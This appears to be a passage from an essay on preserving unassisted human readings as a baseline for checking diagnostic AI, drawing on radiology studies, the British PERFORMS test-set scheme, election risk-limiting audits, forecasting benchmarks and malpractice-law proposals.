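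The lock matters because the final report may be no more independent than in any other workflow. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared five specialists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions with six doctors who used the AI throughout. The specialists ended up agreeing strongly with the AI. The other doctors agreed with it less and were no less accurate. The study had eleven doctors, so this is only a hint, and some of the agreement came from the AI being right. But a hospital that kept only the specialists' final diagnoses could mistake them for independent ones.

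Human-first reading may also improve the final result. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI help for people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Accuracy improved most when they did their own scoring first and then used the AI as a quality check. But many of them preferred to have the AI from the start, because it felt more efficient and made them more confident. A department that lets staff choose when to use the AI will therefore probably lose its unassisted baseline.

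Hiding the AI's marks does not always make a reading unassisted. The MASAI radiologists read without the marks but could see the software's risk score. A programme that already works this way could turn its readings into a baseline by hiding the score as well, which would cost almost nothing. Even two people working without AI may not provide independent readings. In Scotland, the second reader of a mammogram can see the first reader's assessment and identity, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

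Unaided baselines are harder to keep in emergencies. Software that looks for blood clots in the lung can move a suspicious scan to the top of the queue, and a radiologist who finds it there can guess that the software flagged it. A hospital shouldn't delay such scans to protect its baseline. It could mix a few ordinary scans into the top of the queue, though each would slightly delay an urgent one. It may also get some unaided readings without delaying any scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists had already opened a scan before the software's alert arrived. If the radiologist had also written down a finding by then, the alert cannot have influenced it, although scans that radiologists open early may not be typical.

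### What reading first costs

Keeping an unassisted baseline mainly takes time that radiologists would otherwise save by trusting the software. In the German study, they typically spent 14 seconds less on a scan if the software had tagged it as normal. A programme that hid the tags and lost that saving would need about 390 more hours of radiologists' time for every 100,000 scans now tagged as normal. Comparing the two results would take additional time.

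Michael Bernstein, whose team ran the mock-juror experiments, says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce a radiologist's liability for a missed finding. He thinks each practice has to decide for itself whether that is worth the time. A practice that considers only the legal benefit will probably read first without AI less often than it should, because the baseline also helps other hospitals that use the same software.

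In programmes where two people already read every scan, having one person read it before consulting the AI could save work. The tie-break arrangement Berger and colleagues tested needed 122 to 149 human readings per 100 cases, compared with at least 200 for double reading. Mammograms would probably need fewer tie-breaks, since most are plainly normal.

A radiologist who reads a scan first, knowing that the AI's results will appear in a moment, might search less carefully. Her locked readings would then understate what she can do alone. A hospital could test this by announcing in advance that the AI's results for certain sessions will not arrive until the next morning. If her first readings are better in those sessions, the prospect of help has been making her less careful. Patients whose scans are not urgent would wait at most one extra day.

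### Test sets with known answers

Even if radiologists read every mammogram without AI, a hospital would need a long time to learn much about how many cancers they miss, because cancer is rare. To detect a fall of six percentage points in the share of cancers that radiologists catch, a programme needs roughly as many cancers as the colonoscopy study needed patients, about 820 in each period. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, that means screening about 137,000 women per period. *Look how far we have come*, a review of training for mammogram readers, notes that clinical audits can take several years to collect enough data to rate a reader.

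A test set avoids the wait by including far more cancers than readers would normally see. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in Britain must take part in the PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) scheme. *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023) describes sets of 60 cases, available twice a year, that mix difficult cancers with normal and benign mammograms. The right answers are known from biopsies or from three years of normal follow-up.

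*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used ten of these sets, which together contained 318 breasts with cancer, or about 32 per set. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would need to read about 5,300 ordinary screens to see 32 cancers. British readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so one set gives a reader about as many cancers as a year of ordinary work at that minimum.

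Such a scheme can reveal differences that would otherwise stay hidden. In one round, 59 new readers found 72% of the cancers on average, while 726 more experienced readers found 86%, according to *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*. If future newcomers train with AI from the start, the organisers can compare them with those 59. If a gap stayed wide as the newcomers gained experience, that would be early evidence that they were not learning to find cancers without AI.

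The records also let the organisers test new software against old human readings. Readers worked through the ten sets between 2012 and 2023, and the AI read the same cases in 2023. The average reader recognised 87.5% of the breasts with cancer and correctly cleared 79% of the others. The AI recognised 88.7% and cleared 87%. Lunit, which developed the AI, funded the research but had no part in producing it. Nobody had to give up AI for this comparison, because the 1,258 readers had already read the cases. The organisers can repeat it with every new version of the software, as long as developers never train on the cases.

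The organisers could also use the same records to measure how useful people are as a check on this product, which matters more for oversight. The AI missed cancer in 36 of the 318 breasts that had it, and the organisers could count how many of those 36 each reader caught. They could then use Ghanem's proposed ratio to assess how independent each reader is of the software.

PERFORMS takes little of a reader's time for what it provides. If a case takes two minutes, a reader spends four hours a year on the scheme. It also needs experts to choose the cases and mark the tumours. Australia's government pays for a similar scheme called BREAST, which supplied the results of 537 readers for *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases*.

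PERFORMS scores may not show how carefully readers work day to day, because readers know the test sets are full of cancers and may look harder or raise more alarms than usual. There is some evidence that the scores do reflect ordinary work. *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018* mentions a regional study that found a strong correlation between readers' cancer detection on PERFORMS and in real screening, and the 2023 symposium paper cites later work with similar findings. But these studies compared readers with one another. If AI made all of them less attentive at work, their real performance could fall even though the best readers on the test were still the best at work.

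Test sets also go out of date. Most cancers in the older sets were included because people found them, so these sets may contain few cancers that only software detects. Readers also view the cases on their ordinary workstations. Once those have AI built in, the organisers will have to make sure it is off, or the baseline will end up measuring assisted work without anyone noticing.

### Paying some specialists to stay in practice

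If most radiologists come to rely on AI, an institution could pay a small group to keep reading scans without it. Froomkin and colleagues considered a tax on diagnostic AI to fund a corps of expert radiologists, either at the National Institutes of Health or spread among teaching hospitals. These radiologists would monitor the AI's accuracy, label new training data, do research and respond to medical emergencies.

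Froomkin and colleagues found this more attractive than a general tax to discourage AI. Patients would pay for a general tax, and if it did discourage AI use, some would get a less accurate diagnosis. A levy that only has to fund a corps can be much smaller. If 20 specialists cost $500,000 a year each, including overheads, a levy of 50 cents on each of 20 million scans would pay for them.

They had no good answer to how large the corps should be, because no market would set its size. Its workload gives a rough idea. If a programme screens a million women a year and wants unaided readings of a random 2%, it needs 20,000 readings a year, which is the British minimum workload for four readers. The sample would contain about 120 cancers, enough to reveal a drastic failure of the software within a year but not a gradual decline. The corps could learn more from the same number of readings by concentrating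 on scans that the software had only just cleared.

Recruiting the corps may be harder than funding it. Froomkin and colleagues doubted that good doctors would choose a career of shadowing machines over treating patients. That is also why they did not trust AI companies to maintain a corps themselves. Breaking ties would give the doctors a more rewarding job. Berger and colleagues point out that only a minority of cases need a tie-break, so hospitals could reserve that role for their best people. In their data, the arrangement did much better when the tie-breaker was a high performer.

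A corps of the best radiologists, reading scans without AI, would be a good check on the software but a misleading baseline for everyone else. If its members found 90% of cancers, an ordinary radiologist working unaided might find fewer. The corps would also need new members who had learned to read scans unaided, so some trainees would have to spend years practising a skill that most of their colleagues no longer used. If a government cut the budget for a decade and then restored it, rebuilding the corps would still take years of training.

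### How election officials check counting machines

Election officials already check machines with a modest amount of human work. In most of the United States, voters mark paper ballots and scanners count them. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials then draw ballots at random and people read them by eye. If the machine count gives the wrong winner, the audit has at most a small chance, such as 5%, of letting the result stand. Colorado has audited elections this way statewide since 2017.

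Suppose the scanners' count shows Alice beating Bob by 55% to 45%. Misreading one ballot can change the gap between them by at most two votes. So if Alice did not win, the scanners must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. In that case, 59 ballots drawn at random would all match the scanners' records less than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. If officials check 59 ballots and all match, they can stop.

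| Reported lead | Ballots misread if the winner is wrong | Matching ballots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | at least 5% | 59 |
| 2 points | at least 1% | 299 |
| 0.2 points | at least 0.1% | 2,995 |

The sample size depends on how close the race was and hardly at all on how many people voted. If some ballots do not match, officials draw more, and if the sample cannot confirm the result, they count every ballot by hand. In 2020, Georgia's presidential race was so close that officials hand-counted about five million ballots.

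A hospital could copy several features of this system. Voters mark their papers before the machine reads them, so the evidence is independent of the machine. Officials draw the sample after the machine's result is recorded. The rules also set in advance what happens if the check goes badly, whereas a hospital may not have decided beforehand how many missed tumours in a sample would be too many.

The same arithmetic applies to scans. To be 95% confident that the software wrongly clears fewer than one scan in 2,000, people would have to reread about 6,000 cleared scans and find no cancer in any of them. If they found any cancers, they would need a larger sample, as lawyers do when they find relevant documents among those their software discarded.

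The comparison fails because reading scans takes skill that can fade. Almost anyone can read a ballot, and people don't forget how just because a scanner usually does the counting. But a radiologist who is out of practice may reread 6,000 scans and overlook the same faint tumours as the software, and the hospital would then wrongly conclude that the software was safe. Election officials need honest people and paper, but a hospital also needs people who can still read scans without the software.

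### Could rival AIs provide the baseline?

Froomkin and colleagues also looked for ways to avoid depending on people. One was to split patients into groups and have a separate AI learn from each, like red and blue teams that periodically exchange their best ideas. They rejected it because AI usually becomes more accurate with more data, so dividing the data could give everyone worse care.

Froomkin and colleagues preferred another version, in which rival AIs all have the full data but differ in design, as hurricane models do. Forecasters combine several hurricane models because the combination does better than any one of them. But building a medical AI is expensive and each additional use is cheap, so one company may end up with the whole market. Companies also guard their data, and Froomkin and colleagues thought governments might have to make them license it to competitors. Courts would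 then have to decide how many AIs a careful doctor should consult.

Later evidence that models from different companies share many errors weakens the 2019 case for rival models. Even if rival models caught each other's errors, a hospital would not learn from them how well its doctors read scans, so they can't replace a human baseline.

### Do Metaculus's professional forecasters work without AI?

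The forecasting platform Metaculus maintains a human benchmark for AI by paying ten experienced forecasters, whom it calls Pros, to answer the same questions as AI bots. It scores both after the events have happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led the best bots by 20 points per question. The lead was 1.25 points in the first months of 2026 and 0.26 by the summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant.

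We can't assume that the Pros worked without AI. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* says the organisers hid the Pros' and bots' forecasts from each other, but its description of the method mentions neither a rule against consulting other AI nor whether the Pros did so. They had three days for each question, which was enough time to consult a chatbot. They could also see and discuss each other's forecasts, so the ten of them did not forecast independently.

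Whether the Pros used AI affects what the near-tie means. If they didn't, the bots have caught up with very good human forecasters. If they did, the bots have caught up with very good forecasters who had help from AI and might do worse without it. Metaculus already surveys bot builders about their methods, so it could easily ask the Pros about theirs. Better still, it could randomly choose half the Pros for each question to work without AI, and hide their forecasts from the other half.

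Customers who only want a forecast may also stop paying the people who provide baselines like this one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that hiring a team of top forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and argues that AI now does the job at least as well.

### Protecting people who disagree

A locked first reading creates a new legal risk. Suppose a radiologist records a tumour, sees that the software has marked nothing, and changes her report to normal. If the tumour was real, the patient's lawyer can use the locked reading to show that she had found it, which nobody would otherwise have known. Radiologists may respond by recording vague first readings, which would be useless as a baseline, so hospitals that want honest ones need to offer some protection from this risk.

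Froomkin and colleagues considered several changes to malpractice law. They rejected a rule that failing to use AI is never malpractice, because it would remove a reason to use AI carefully and would not reduce the financial pressure to replace doctors. They also rejected a return to judging doctors by local custom, for similar reasons and because it could slow the spread of other medical technology.

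They found a narrower exception more appealing. A doctor would still have to consult the AI, but overruling it would be malpractice only if the doctor was grossly negligent. Failing to overrule it when the doctor should have could still be malpractice. This would protect most honest disagreement. They worried that it would also protect too many bad overrides, harming patients who would have benefited from the AI's correct diagnosis.

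Their preferred rule sets the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a human doctor. A patient could not win a case merely by showing that the doctor had departed from the AI's advice, but the doctor would still have to show that the decision was appropriate. They admit that this rule would give up much of the saving from AI and that some people might no longer be able to afford care. They call it the least bad option and do not expect it to be permanent.

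The rule would keep doctors involved, but it would not by itself preserve a baseline, because a doctor can review the AI's answer without first reaching her own. Courts or legislators could fix this by treating a judgment she recorded before seeing the AI's answer as good evidence of meaningful review. Mock jurors already seem to view a radiologist more favorably if she read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

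Doctors who disagree with the AI also need to know how often it is wrong, partly because mock jurors were more lenient when they were told error rates. A published rate from the vendor's trial is better than nothing, but a hospital can calculate the rate for its own patients and software version by comparing its locked readings with patients' later results.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes something similar for American government agencies, which reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventory. Each agency would keep a dossier on an AI system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and courts would defer more readily to agencies that had properly audited their systems. Hospitals could adopt a similar rule. A hospital that wants its staff to defer to the software should first have to show a current audit, and a major update should require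 a new one.

### Auditing agreement

Hospitals can also check whether their reviewers still judge cases independently. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tabulated how often radiologists reported a clot when the software had flagged one and when it had not, by time of day and by group of radiologists. A department could do this every month with its existing records. If radiologists agree with the software much more often on night shifts, for instance, they may be deferring to it because they are tired.

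The final reports alone can hide the problem, though. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, and her locked first readings differ from the AI's on 60. She then changes 45 of those readings to match the AI, so her final reports agree with it on 985 of the 1,000. That agreement could mean that both are excellent or that she defers to the AI without thinking.

| When her first reading differed from the AI's | AI was right | She was right |
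|---|---|---|
| She changed to the AI's answer | 33 | 12 |
| She kept her own | 3 | 12 |

Follow-up tests show that the AI was right on 36 of the 60 and she was right on 24. She accepted nearly all of its good corrections, so the software has made her more accurate overall. But she also gave up 12 of the 24 findings she had right. A hospital that knew this could have a colleague review her disagreements with the software before she changed her findings, and save some of those 12 patients from a wrong report. If it had kept only the final reports, it couldn't tell those 12 scans from ones on which she and the software had agreed from the start.
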